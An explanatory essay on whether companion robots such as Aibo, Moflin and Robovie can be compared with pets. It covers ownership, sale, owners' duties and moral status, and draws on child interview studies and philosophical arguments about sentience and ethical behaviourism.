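# Pets and the Moral Status of Robots: Ownership, Sale, Good Treatment and Respect

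## What is being compared when a robot is likened to a pet?

A companion robot is a machine sold to keep someone company and invite affection. Many are shaped like animals, but a talking tabletop robot also counts. The wider class of artificial companions includes both companion robots and companions that exist only as software, such as a character in a phone app. People who wonder how they ought to treat artificial companions often reason from pets. People own, buy and sell dogs and cats, yet hardly anyone doubts that owners have to look after them.

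Reasoning from pets to robots is an argument by analogy, which infers that two things alike in some respects are also alike in another. The inference is sound only if the known similarities are relevant to the one being inferred. Someone whose last two cars from one maker ran for fifteen years has good reason to expect the same of a third if all three have the same engine, but not if they share only a colour. Whether the comparison with pets is sound likewise depends on what pets and robots have in common.

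### What makes an animal a pet

In ordinary speech, a pet is an animal that someone owns, names, feeds, shelters and keeps for company. Scholars have struggled to turn this into a precise definition, and Wrye (2009), in *Beyond Pets*, collects their attempts and finds counterexamples to each. Children in some school programmes raise farm animals as pets and then see them go to slaughter, so pets cannot be defined as animals that people never eat. Many pets hunt, race, work on farms or produce litters for sale, so pets are not kept purely for pleasure either. Defining pets as animals that people treat with unusual kindness leaves out the neglected dog, which is surely still a pet. The treatment also cannot be unusual if tens of millions of animals receive it.

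Wrye concludes that people make something a pet by investing emotion in it and treating it accordingly. Nothing in an animal itself makes it a pet, so a pet need not be alive. Her test case is the virtual pet, especially the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from Bandai with a small creature on its screen. An alarm sounds when the creature needs food, medicine, play or a scolding, and if the owner ignores it, the creature sickens and dies. Bereaved owners have written obituaries and held funerals online. Children give teddy bears affection too, but they have to imagine a bear's needs, whereas the Tamagotchi's needs are built into the toy. Wrye also cites a study in which young children judged a stuffed dog and a robot dog similarly but were more inquisitive and reciprocal with the robot, and some flinched when it moved. She considers virtual pets to be pets and thinks it is a mistake to call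 them imitations.

This works well against anyone who thinks that "pet" names a biological kind, but it is a loose account of what a pet is. Wrye declines to give criteria of her own. She opens with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen years visiting wild grizzly bears in Alaska, naming them, singing to them and telling them he loved them. If treatment is all that counts, the grizzlies may well have been his pets. But he did not own them and they did not depend on him, and ownership and dependence raise most of the moral questions about keeping pets.

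Even if Wrye is right that a robot can be a pet, calling it one tells us very little about how to treat it. Wrye accepts that animals are sentient and virtual pets are not, but says that this difference has no bearing on which of them are pets. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as a dog's pain when it has a thorn in its paw, and it has a great deal of bearing on moral status. Something has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A boy who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, whereas a boy who slashes a football wrongs the football's owner at most. Kicking the dog wrongs it whether it is a pet or a stray, so whatever makes the kick wrong does not depend on the dog's being a pet.

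### The machines

The best-known companion robot is Aibo, a robot dog that Sony first sold in 1999, dropped in 2006 and revived in 2018. Gulf News' *Uncertain future for aibo as Sony ends Japan sales* puts its American price at more than 3,000 dollars. Production has since ended, according to ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026), though Sony repairs robots that owners have donated and places them in hospitals under what it calls an adoption programme. Aibo walks, barks, cocks its head and recognises its owner's face. Sony's *Help Guide* says it has curiosity, desires for affection and sleep, and emotions "similar to delight, anger, sorrow and pleasure". The robot registers a stroke on the head as a compliment and a tap on the back as a scolding. It takes about three years to reach what Sony calls maturity, and its personality may become clingy or wild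 depending on how its owner raises it. These descriptions are good evidence of how the robot behaves and how Sony would like owners to think about it, but not that Aibo feels anything.

Moflin, from the watchmaker Casio, is a furry robot about the size of a guinea pig that doesn't resemble any particular species. It wriggles and squeaks when patted and recognises its owner's voice. According to *Adorable, Approachable Androids?*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, it adapts over 50 days, settling into one of some four million possible patterns of movement and sound. Casio's *Frequently Asked Questions Before Purchase* says it has "emotions like a living creature". The Straits Times' *Casio to expand sales of popular AI pet robot Moflin* reports that it costs 64,900 yen and that Casio has sold more than 20,000 since November 2024. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable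 robot*, describes the Familiar, a furry prototype that Colin Angle, the former head of the robot-vacuum firm iRobot, unveiled in May 2026. Its makers say it is more than a robot pet, because its personality is supposed to develop as its relationship with its owner deepens.

Some artificial companions have no body. On the website Neopets, which Wrye describes, a player creates a creature, picks its name, sex and disposition, and then earns points to buy it food, toys and medicine. The creature makes requests and expresses feelings about its owner. A player who no longer wants it can abandon it at an adoption centre, where another player may adopt it. More recent software companions are chatbots that can use what the user told them earlier.

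Owners of robot pets have powers that no pet owner has, the simplest of which is the power to switch the robot off. A short press on the button at the back of Aibo's neck puts it into sleep mode, and a two-second press turns it off for as long as the owner likes. Casio's Moflin has a switch at its rear. The nearest equivalent for a dog is a general anaesthetic, which people don't give to dogs for the owner's convenience.

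An owner can also erase what the robot has learned. According to Sony's *Restoring aibo to the default state (Initialization)*, a reset returns the robot to the condition in which it was delivered and permanently clears its "memories with its owner". An owner must also reset the robot to change the sex chosen at set-up. A dog keeps its habits, fears and attachments when it changes hands, but Sony's *Transferring aibo* says that anyone passing on an Aibo should reset it first, because the new owner might otherwise see the previous owner's personal data.

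A robot's data, unlike a pet's memories, can also be copied. Sony's cloud service regularly backs up an Aibo's data, and owners can publish the tricks they have taught so that other people's robots acquire them. If a Moflin breaks, the repair centre can sometimes use saved records to restore it to its state on an earlier date. Without those records, it comes back reset, according to Casio's *Are there any precautions when requesting Recovery?* A vet cannot restore a cat to its state last month, and cloning produces a genetic twin with none of the first cat's memories. In principle, the data the firms store could also go into two bodies.

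The owner does not hold all of these powers, however. Raising an Aibo requires a subscription to Sony's cloud service, so the robot depends on its manufacturer as well as its owner. A dog, by contrast, does not need its breeder to stay in business. Sony is ending sales in Japan but has said it will keep the service running.

### Why the comparison attracts people

Most of the things we deal with are either tools or persons. A hammer's owner may leave it in a drawer for ten years or throw it away, while nobody may own a person. A companion robot doesn't fit neatly into either category, since its owner bought it in a shop and may grieve when it breaks. Pets are a familiar middle case, because people own them and they still matter morally.

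Ownership is a bundle of separable rights over a thing (to possess it, use it, exclude others from it, alter it, transfer it and destroy it), together with the duties attached to them. The owner of a bicycle, for example, can lend it to a friend while keeping the right to sell or scrap it, and must keep the brakes working if she rides it on the road. Wrye notes that Canadian law treats pets as possessions, but few people think a dog's owner has every right over it that a cyclist has over a bicycle, so the dog seems a promising model for the robot. The model assumes that owning dogs is acceptable. Some critics of pet keeping deny this, and for them the comparison would count against owning robots that matter morally.

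In her book *The New Breed* and in an interview with Kozlov, *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, the MIT Media Lab robot ethicist Kate Darling argues that robots are better compared with animals than with humans. She says people compare robots with humans by reflex, which misleads them because artificial intelligence works very differently from ours. Like robots, animals can sense, make decisions and learn, and people have long put them to work because their skills differ from human ones, as a farmer does with an ox. Comparing robots with animals also changes what people worry about. Someone who hears that a lonely uncle is getting a robot may fear that it will replace his friends, but people don't usually have that fear about a dog.

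Darling's comparison of robots to animals is persuasive as advice about what to expect from robots and what to build them for. It does not show that a robot has the same claim to care as a dog, and she does not say that it does. She grants that robots are not exactly like animals, and her argument for protecting some robots by law is separate. Her reading of history is not especially comforting either. People have treated most animals as tools and products and a few as companions, and she expects them to treat robots the same way, though she does not say that they should.

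Parviainen and Turja (2021), in *Toward Abiozoomorphism in Social Robotics?*, reject the comparison. They argue that house pets have their own lives, initiatives and cognition, whereas people design and determine what a social robot does. They add that we value willing company, which a companion programmed to be present cannot give us. They also worry about the comparison's effect on animals, whose standing in society has advanced more slowly than that of some robots. The difference in autonomy is real, and it is a serious problem for anyone who argues from "we treat it like a pet" to "we owe it what we owe a pet". The appeal to willing company is weaker, because Parviainen and Turja say that physical restraint rules it out just as programming does. A caged hamster would therefore fail the same test as the robot, and we do not usually conclude that we owe a hamster nothing.

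### Four questions

Some of those who compare robots with pets want to know only what the human gets out of it. *Using robot pets instead of companion animals for older people* (2018), for instance, argues that a robot may sometimes do an older person as much good as an animal would. The moral questions are different, and there are four of them:

- Does the robot have moral status?
- What does its owner owe, whether to the robot or to somebody else?
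- May the owner sell it?
- Is it acceptable to own it in the first place?

The four questions can have different answers, though they are easy to confuse because we tend to have settled views on all four about dogs. Even if a robot has no moral status, its owner could still have indirect duties, which are duties to someone else, or to oneself, about how to treat a thing. A man who borrows his neighbour's ladder owes it to the neighbour not to leave it out in the rain. In the same way, a parent might owe it to a child not to throw out a robot the child loves.

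Moral status also would not tell us what the owner in particular has to do. Everyone has a duty not to kick a dog, but only its owner has a duty to feed it. The owner's duty is a special obligation, which a person owes to a particular individual because of something they did or a relationship they have. Parents, for example, must feed their own children but not every child in the street. Even someone who is sure that a robot has moral status would still have to ask whether buying it could create a special obligation.

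Whether something may be sold is also a separate question from whether it has moral status. People sell dogs, which have moral status. A ring has none, but someone who promised their grandmother to keep one may be obliged not to sell it. An owner with a special obligation to a companion might breach it by selling the companion, or might meet it by finding the companion a better home.

The last question is about the owner's power, and kind treatment may not settle it. Domination means being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly. A tenant is dominated if her landlord could evict her on a whim, even if he is pleasant and unlikely to do so. A pet's keeper decides what it eats, where it goes and whether it breeds. Wrye discusses Yi-Fu Tuan's view that affection for pets is the softer side of dominance. She thinks it contains some truth but is too narrow to explain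 what people and their animals are to each other.

An owner might reply that she respects her companion, which could mean either of two things. Recognition respect is giving proper weight to what someone is when deciding how to act towards them, as a driver does when she stops for a pedestrian she has never met. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's conduct or character, like the regard we have for an honest colleague and lose when we catch him lying. An owner can have appraisal respect without recognition respect, as when a man greatly admires his sheepdog's work but sells her without considering what the move will be like for her.

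The four questions are partly connected. If a robot cannot be wronged, any objection to owning it has to rest on how ownership affects people. But even if a robot can be wronged, owning it might still be permissible, as most people believe owning a dog is.

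## How do people reason from pets to robots when they are asked?

Psychologists have asked children some of these questions, usually in interviews after the children had met a robot. Many of the children thought it was wrong to mistreat the robot, but very few said that nobody could own it or sell it. Most people hold similar views about dogs. But the children may not have reached their views by thinking about dogs, and in the most detailed study some of them were clearly thinking about people.

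### The Robovie study

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes how 90 children responded to a robot called Robovie. There were 30 children each aged 9, 12 and 15, with equal numbers of boys and girls. Robovie is a research robot from Japan with a head, two arms and wheels, and it has worked as a museum guide. It spent 15 minutes with each child and behaved much as a companion robot might, though nobody had bought it for company.

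A researcher controlled Robovie from out of sight, partly so that it could do things beyond any robot of the time and partly so that every child had nearly the same experience. The robot greeted the child by name, shook hands and explained the coral in an aquarium. It disagreed with the experimenter about where the coral came from, and the experimenter conceded. It asked for help with a ball that was blocking its path, complimented the child's shoes, wrongly calling them orange, and then apologised. After a round of the guessing game I Spy, it asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

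While Robovie was still guessing in the next round, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough guesses. She replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that it did matter and that she had hurt its feelings. As she led Robovie away by the arm, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark.

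Each child then had a 50-minute interview. Most said that Robovie had feelings (60%), could be sad (64%) and could be their friend (77%). Only 14% said it was a living being, though another 38% placed it somewhere between living and non-living or said that neither word fitted. Just over half (54%) said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet. Almost all the children (98%) said the same about putting a person in a closet, and all of them thought it was all right to put a broom in one.

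A child might object to putting Robovie in the closet only because she wanted to finish the game. The researchers therefore applied a stricter test. A child also had to say that shutting Robovie in the closet would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and had to give a reason based on Robovie's welfare or fair treatment. On this test, 31% judged that the experimenter had wronged Robovie, which comes close to saying that it has moral status. The figure may well be too low, because only 74% passed the same test when the victim was a person, and few children can have doubted that shutting someone in a closet wrongs them.

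The children were more willing to defend Robovie's turn in the game. Seventy-three percent said it was not all right to cut the turn short, and 88% agreed with Robovie that this was unfair.

### Owning Robovie and selling it

The interviewer also asked "Can a person own Robovie?" and "Can a person sell Robovie?" Only 14% of the children said no to the first question and 11% to the second. Kahn and colleagues report the share who said no, which is easy to misread as the share who said yes.

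The 86% figure for whether a person could own Robovie covers every answer except a clear no, including answers from children who were undecided or wanted to say something in between. The share who said yes may therefore be smaller. *Coding Manual for the “Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet”* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2010), the guide used to classify the interviews, allowed for children who thought a person might own Robovie in the way that parents "own" their child. The 2012 paper does not report how many children gave answers like that, so its summary that the children believed Robovie could be bought and sold goes slightly further than its figures support.

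Towards the end of the interview, the children heard a story in which aliens come to Earth and find Robovie there but no humans. The aliens leave Robovie in a warehouse while they think about what to do. After two years they make it their maid. Eventually they stop liking it and sell it to other aliens on their home planet. This time 63% of the children said the sale was not all right. In another ending, 79% objected when the aliens crushed Robovie for recycling.

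The table shows the percentage of each age group who gave the answer in the left-hand column.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Not all right for aliens to keep Robovie in a warehouse | 87 | 80 | 50 | 72 |
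| Not all right for aliens to make Robovie their maid | 83 | 77 | 57 | 72 |
| Not all right for aliens to sell Robovie | 70 | 73 | 47 | 63 |
| Not all right for aliens to crush Robovie | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

The 15-year-olds were less protective of Robovie than the younger children on each of these questions. Across all 14 moral questions in the interview, they took Robovie's side on an average of 5.6, compared with 8.3 for the 9-year-olds and 8.9 for the 12-year-olds. But the 15-year-olds were split. Nearly half took Robovie's side on almost none of the questions, while the rest scored higher than the average younger child. This makes it hard to conclude that children simply grow out of moral concern for robots. Kahn and colleagues also included no adults, so the study can't show what happens at later ages.

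At every age, far more children objected to the aliens' sale than said that a person could not sell Robovie. Almost half of the 15-year-olds thought the aliens were wrong, but only one said that a person could not sell Robovie. Overall, about half of the 90 children must have objected to the aliens' sale without saying that a person could not sell Robovie.

### Why the aliens' sale seemed worse

One possible explanation is the wording. "Can a person sell Robovie?" could be about what is possible or what the law allows. A thief can sell a stolen bicycle, but it isn't all right for him to do so. The question about the aliens was whether the sale was all right, so a child could consistently answer yes about Robovie and no about the aliens.

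If wording were the whole explanation, we would expect many children to object when asked whether it is all right for people to sell a robot. Shen (2015), in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, asked almost exactly that question of 120 children, half aged 8 or 9 and half aged 14 or 15. Half of each age group met a robot called Momo, a toy about a foot high with a smartphone for a face, and the other half met the same character on a phone without the body. Momo introduced itself, told a joke and talked about its hobbies. Then a visitor, annoyed that Momo kept misunderstanding, hit it on the head with a book.

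Of the children who met Momo, 7% of the younger ones and none of the older ones said it was not all right to own and sell the robot. They evidently understood that the question was about permission, since they all said it was not all right to own and sell a human. The wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain why 63% objected to the aliens' sale. The comparison isn't perfect, because Momo was a much cruder machine than Robovie seemed to be and never begged not to be put away. Hearing Robovie beg may have made children more protective, but that would not explain why so few of those same children objected to a person selling it.

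Another difference is that the aliens had a poor claim to Robovie. They had neither built it nor bought it, and one child objected that "they don't really own him". Another said the aliens could sell Robovie if they wanted, because they had found it and there was nobody else to own it. A third conceded that they didn't really own it but thought the sale was fine because nobody else had claimed it. These children were arguing about who owned Robovie, and they could have had the same argument about an abandoned car. A child could object to this sale without objecting to selling robots in general, just as someone could object to the sale of a stolen dog but not to selling dogs.

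The absence of humans may also have mattered. The researchers took people out of the story to find out whether children thought Robovie mattered independently of humans. When the aliens crush Robovie, no human owner loses anything, so a child who objects is more likely to be objecting for Robovie's sake. But the method did not remove all human interests. One child thought Robovie would be too valuable to crush if it was the only thing left of our civilisation, which is a reason to preserve it as a relic. Taking people away also removes the owner, and a child could think that Robovie's interests count, but less than those of a person who has paid for it.

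Finally, the aliens behaved badly. They had locked Robovie up and put it to work, and they sold it because they no longer liked it. The question about a person selling Robovie gave no motive. One child complained that the sale would be "like getting a dog for a day" and then deciding to sell it. This is the clearest reasoning from pets that Kahn and colleagues quote. The child seems to be criticising people who get a dog without much thought and get rid of it as soon as they lose interest. Someone who thinks that could still accept selling a dog, or a robot, for a better reason.

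Other children worried about what the sale would be like for Robovie. One thought it might have become attached to the aliens who first had it. Another said it was used to Earth and probably didn't want to go to another planet. People raise much the same concerns when a family gives up a dog, although whether such concerns limit an owner's right to sell is a separate question.

All these differences arise at once, so we cannot tell from the study how much each contributed. The researchers also classified children's reasons about the aliens' sale but not about the plain questions on owning and selling, so we know a good deal about why children objected to the aliens but very little about why so few ruled out a sale by a person. A cleaner test would be to ask children whether it is all right for someone who bought Robovie to sell it because she is tired of it, and then change one detail at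 a time.

### Dogs, slaves and friends

The manual contains many more of the children's replies. Kahn and colleagues use them to illustrate the kinds of reasons children gave, but don't say how common each kind was, so the replies show the range of the children's thinking without showing what most of them thought.

A few of the replies mention dogs, usually to check whether some treatment is acceptable. One child said that you wouldn't put your dog in the closet, and another that you wouldn't put your dog in a "dog crusher". Both used the dog as an example of something that people may not treat however they like. Neither said what made Robovie enough like a dog for the analogy to hold.

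More of the quoted replies compare Robovie with people. One child said that selling it was "just like slavery". Another also called it slavery, and maintained this when the interviewer asked whether that applied even to a robot. Several who thought Robovie should have a vote mentioned the history of women's suffrage. Perhaps we should expect this from children who had just played a game with a talking robot that complained about unfairness. A robot that barked and wagged its tail might have made more of them think of pets.

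Whether it is acceptable to sell Robovie depends heavily on whether it is compared to a dog or a person. If it is like a dog, selling it might be acceptable as long as it goes to a good home, but if it is like a person, selling it is wrong however good the home. Two children could therefore agree that the aliens should not have sold Robovie but disagree about whether its next owner could sell it.

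When the interviewer asked whether a person could own Robovie, one child answered "no but also yes", and explained that someone could take Robovie as a friend and not as a slave, as the child had just done. The child may have meant that friendship makes owning Robovie acceptable, or may have been using "own" to mean little more than "have" or "spend time with". If other children understood the word in the second way, their answers are weaker evidence of their views on ownership than they appear to be. The interview did not cover the philosophical question of whether friendship could answer an objection to ownership.

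The children who accepted the sale often did so because they thought Robovie had no feelings. One saw nothing morally wrong with trading a robot because "you're not hurting anyone with real feelings". Another said that Robovie had no will, emotions or soul and was only a lot of metal. Many of the children who accepted the sale and many who objected to it agreed that feelings were what mattered, but they disagreed about whether Robovie had any.

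One child said that the aliens could make Robovie work for them if someone had programmed it to like the work, because then it would enjoy it. This argument has no exact counterpart for pets. People breed sheepdogs that are keen to herd, but they can't give a particular dog new likes. An owner who could do that to a robot could easily make almost any treatment agreeable to it, which ought to make us wary of the argument.

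In one interview task, children ranked cards marked "dog", "human", "computer" and "broom" by how much each resembled Robovie. They did this four times, for being alive, being a friend, having memories and owning. The last ranking might have shown whether children think owning a robot is more like owning a dog or owning a computer, but the 2012 paper does not report it. The results would need careful reading, because children could rank the cards by who can be an owner. The manual gives the example of a child who puts the human card first because a human can own Robovie, and the rule was to record that ranking anyway.

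### Robots and pets side by side

Earlier studies of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, give very different impressions of how many people think it has moral status. In one, researchers analysed more than 3,000 postings in online forums for people interested in Aibo, most of them presumably adults. According to Kahn and colleagues, 60% of the postings described the robot as having mental states and 59% treated it as a social being, but only 12% attributed moral status to it. One member called his Aibo a pal and part of the family, and said it was "more of a person" to him than a toy.

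In the other study, 72 children aged 7 to 15 spent time with an Aibo and with a live Australian shepherd dog. The researchers concluded that 76% granted moral status to the robot and 86% to the dog. The figure for the robot fell with age, from 86% among the youngest children to 64% among the oldest.

The two studies measured different things. People on a forum write about whatever interests them, and someone who asks how to fix a leg joint hasn't denied that the robot has moral status. The 12% figure therefore measures how often the subject came up, even though the researchers counted generously, including remarks about respect, care and blame. The children, however, had to answer direct questions. Two of the five were whether it was OK to throw Aibo in the garbage and whether it was OK to destroy it, if the child had stopped liking it. Kahn and colleagues point out that someone might say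 no to both about an expensive computer, simply because it would be a waste. The forum figure therefore probably underestimates how many people believe robots have moral status, and the children's figure probably overestimates it.

Children also treat the robots as something between toys and animals. Shen describes a study in which 80 preschool children played with an Aibo and a stuffed dog. The researchers counted 184 instances of rough handling or other mistreatment of the stuffed dog and 39 of the robot. But the older children who met both an Aibo and a real dog stayed closer to the real dog and touched it more. The preschoolers may have been gentler with the robot because it moved and responded to them, or because it looked easier to break.

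Shen's own study allows the most direct comparison because each child answered the same questions about Momo, a human, a pet such as a cat or dog, and a basic mobile phone. The table gives percentages for the children who met the robot. In each pair, the first figure is for the 8- and 9-year-olds and the second is for the 14- and 15-year-olds.

| Answer | Robot | Pet | Human | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
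| Not all right to own and sell it | 7 / 0 | 3 / 7 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| It has a right not to be owned and sold | 7 / 3 | 10 / 20 | 100 / 97 | 0 / 0 |
| Not all right to experiment on it | 55 / 3 | 90 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 10 / 0 |

The children also said whether it was wrong to hit each of the four. Almost all of them thought it was morally wrong to hit a pet, and 93% of the younger children thought the same about hitting the robot, compared with 43% of the older ones. These figures are not comparable with the 31% who thought the experimenter had wronged Robovie, because Shen accepted a wider range of reasons as moral. One of these reasons was that someone had programmed feelings into Momo, an idea many of the children came up with themselves.

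The younger children answered much the same way about the robot as about a pet. They thought it was wrong to hit either and all right to own and sell both. Their answers differed clearly only on experiments, where they were more protective of the pet. The older children's answers about the robot were more like their answers about a phone, except that many still objected to hitting the robot.

Nearly every child in Shen's study took the same view of pets that participants in the Robovie study took of Robovie, which was that nobody should shut it in a closet but a person may sell it. Combining these judgments can seem inconsistent, but if it is a mistake about robots, it may also be a mistake about dogs, and one that many adults make.

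A few children seem to have been uneasy about owning and selling pets. Among the teenagers who met the robot, 20% said a pet has a right not to be owned and sold, but only 7% said it was not all right to own and sell one. Some must have thought that pets have this right but that it is all right to own and sell them anyway. They may not have had a firm idea of what a right is, or they may have felt that something was wrong with selling pets but hesitated to condemn what people around them do.

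The children may have given similar answers about robots and pets without reasoning from one to the other. Shen suggests a different explanation, based on research into how children understand rights. Younger children tend to support rights to care and protection more readily than rights to control one's own life. A child who thinks that Momo needs protection but has no life of its own to control would say that hitting it is wrong and selling it is fine, without thinking about dogs. To find out whether the child was reasoning from pets, an interviewer would have to ask her to explain her answer, or see whether it changed after a conversation about pets.

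Children who met Momo as a robot were more likely to think it was wrong to hit it than children who met it only on the phone. Which version they met made no difference to whether they thought it was all right to own and sell Momo. This suggests that people may be less worried about harming companions that exist only as software than about harming robots, but no more worried about selling them.

Adults appear more sceptical than children. In a study summarised by Shen, 42% of 7-year-olds and 52% of 10-year-olds thought it was morally wrong to hit a robot dinosaur called Pleo, compared with 12% of the 26 adults. According to the study, today's children might keep their views as they grow older, since they are growing up with robots and the adults did not, but a survey taken at a single time cannot show whether they will.

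All of these studies are also more than ten years old. Robovie needed a hidden operator to hold a conversation, whereas software can now do it unaided, so children who meet a talking robot today may judge it differently. The participants don't represent children in general, either. Both the Robovie study and Shen's recruited through the University of Washington, most of the children were white, and most of the families in Shen's study earned more than $100,000 a year.

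### What the answers can tell us about ethics

Whether a robot has moral status does not depend on how many people think it does. The children who met Robovie were also in a poor position to judge, because a person was choosing its words, including what it said about being scared, and 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was controlling it. Kahn and colleagues say that robots do not currently have moral status and arguably never can.

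The children's moral reasoning might still have been good. Suppose a girl hears crying from a locked cupboard and insists that somebody open it, and the noise turns out to be a recording. She was right that nobody should leave a frightened child in a cupboard, though there was no child in this one. Similarly, a child who said it was wrong to shut Robovie away because it was scared may have been right that nobody should shut away something that is scared, even if Robovie wasn't.

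Some people doubt that the children meant what they said. The psychologist Herbert Clark has argued that we treat robots as we treat characters in a play, whose troubles can move us although we know they aren't real. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views throughout a long interview, even when the interviewer challenged them. They add that children in the Pleo study, when asked directly, admitted to pretending that a stuffed dog could feel but not to pretending that Pleo could. This is good evidence that most of the children were sincere, although they could still be mistaken about what a robot feels.

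Interviews like these are useful mainly for discovering which reasons people find convincing. The replies suggest that selling a robot may be wrong because the seller has no right to it, because it has become attached to someone, because the seller took it on too lightly, or because selling it is like selling a person. We can examine each reason without knowing how many children gave it, since the comparison with the dog bought for a day would be just as good or bad an argument if only one child had thought of it.

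People's beliefs about robots also matter for indirect duties. If a boy thinks his robot is frightened of the dark, his parents have a reason not to lock it in a cupboard in front of him. The evidence that most of the children thought Robovie had feelings is therefore relevant.

The small number of objections to owning and selling robots is much weaker evidence. Children grow up in a world where people sell animals and robots. When they say it is all right to sell a pet, they may be going by what they have seen adults do. Many children must also have thought it was all right to buy and sell people in places where adults did so.

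## Does what gives a pet moral status carry over to a robot?

Many of the children who met Robovie agreed that feelings were what mattered, and disagreed only about whether it had any. Philosophers who discuss companion robots divide in much the same way. It is easier to see where they part if we set out the reasoning from pets in premises:

1. Pets have moral status.
2. They have it because they have some feature F, and anything else with F would have it too.
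3. Companion robots have F.
4. So companion robots have moral status.

If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that pets have moral status, so the argument depends on finding the right F. F has to be what makes it wrong to kick a dog, and a robot has to have it too. Aibo has four legs, as dogs do, but having four legs isn't what makes kicking a dog wrong. F also has to mean the same thing for the robot as for the dog. An engineer may say that a robot "feels" heat when she means only that its sensor registers a temperature, which is not what we mean when we say a dog feels the heat of a stove.

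Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, reviewed 294 works on whether robots and other artificial entities could matter morally. The writers they surveyed appealed most often to sentience or consciousness. Others proposed autonomy, self-control, rationality, dignity or moral reasoning, but most of these would be odd choices for the feature that gives a pet moral status. A guinea pig, for example, has moral status even though it doesn't reason about morality. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that we should look first for the features that might make an AI system a person, since persons are owed a respect that sentience alone does not require. Perhaps a robot could gain moral status that way, but comparing it with pets would not help to show this, because few people think a guinea pig is a person.

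### Sentience

Sentience is the most obvious candidate for what gives a pet moral status, since a stray can feel a kick as well as a pet can. But it is unclear whether any robot is sentient.

In *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio say that no robot has, or ever will have, what gives a pet moral status. According to ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary from the University of Bergen, they accept that robots and animals are both unlike us, can learn from training, can help or harm people, and can make people attached to them. But they think one difference outweighs these similarities. As John Danaher reconstructs their argument in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), animals have moral status because they can suffer, and robots cannot suffer now or in the future, so the comparison with animals is a misleading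 guide to whether robots have moral status.

Johnson and Verdicchio anticipate the objection that future robots might have states resembling suffering. They reply that such states would differ fundamentally from animal suffering, and that it is unclear what saying a robot suffers could mean except as a metaphor.

The claim that robots cannot suffer is hard to fault as a description of the robots now on sale, whatever their makers say about emotions. But Johnson and Verdicchio also apply it to all future robots, and as Danaher complains, they support this with little more than assertion. They repeat that robots are machines and animals are organisms, which is true, but they would need to explain why only an organism could suffer.

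It is also clear what a robot's suffering would be. "This robot is suffering" would mean what "this dog is suffering" means, that it is having an experience that feels bad. We can understand the sentence even if we have no idea how to check whether it is true, just as we understand the claim that the last woolly mammoth ate grass on the day it died, which we don't know how to check either.

### Behaviour

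Danaher's more ambitious reply starts from how we know that dogs suffer. We cannot look into a dog's mind, but when we see it yelp, cringe and limp, we conclude that it is in pain.

A dog would still have moral status if it couldn't behave this way, so the behaviour itself can't be what gives the dog that status. Suppose a vet gives a dog a drug that paralyses it without dulling pain. If she then begins to cut, she wrongs the dog, even though it lies still.

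In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher allows that sentience may be what ultimately gives an animal its moral status, and says that we find out about sentience through behaviour. His view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is that if a robot behaves in roughly the same way as something we agree has moral status, we ought to grant the robot the same status. He thinks robots can behave in that way, so it can be right to grant them moral status.

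He adds a principle of consistency. Suppose we believe we have certain duties to a dog because of how it behaves, such as yelping. If a robot behaves in roughly the same way, we must either accept the same duties to the robot or reconsider whether that behaviour is a good reason for our duties to the dog.

Danaher asks only for rough equivalence in behavior, because no two people behave exactly alike and a robot doesn't have to fidget or sweat to qualify. He also requires that the robot behave consistently. If a friend limps in complaining of a sore leg and you see him sprinting the next day, you have good reason to think he was pretending. A robot dog that whimpered when someone twisted its leg and then ran about on it as before would be inconsistent in the same way.

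Danaher suggests that if a robot did pass, its owner might need a strong moral reason to damage it, erase its memories or even switch it off. An owner who now switches off her Aibo without a thought would then have to be able to justify doing so.

Danaher does not claim that any existing robot passes, and says only detailed investigation could settle the question. But he thinks the standard may be low, since many people accept that chickens and mice have some moral status despite their limited range of behaviour. This looks optimistic about companion robots. Moflin wriggles and squeaks like a guinea pig, but a guinea pig also forages, hides from danger, favours an injured leg and learns to avoid whatever hurt it. Moflin's four million patterns are not much of a substitute for these behaviours, since even a device as simple as a seven-dial combination lock has ten million settings.

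Perhaps no amount of behaviour would be enough to give a robot moral status. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, borrows a case from the philosophy of mind. A robot has a chip that lists every situation a particular woman could encounter in her life and what she would do in each. The robot looks up each situation and carries out the listed response. This robot, known as a Blockhead twin, behaves just as the woman would, but it has no mind. If a boulder were about to crush them both and we could save only one, we would save the woman without hesitation.

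Danaher can answer this because he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour, and a brain does nothing like looking up a list. Köhler replies that this answer commits Danaher to a theory of what minds are. On this version of ethical behaviourism, the things that deserve moral status are exactly those that have minds according to functionalism. Functionalism is the theory that having a mind means having inner states connected in the right way to each other, to inputs and to outputs.

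Another of Köhler's cases shows why functionalism is controversial. Everyone on Earth does the job of one brain cell by phoning other people according to a set of instructions. Together they run a robot body that behaves like a human being. People who think this arrangement has no mind also tend to think it has no moral status, whereas anyone who became convinced it had a mind would start to worry about shutting it down. Köhler concludes that our judgments about moral status follow our judgments about minds.

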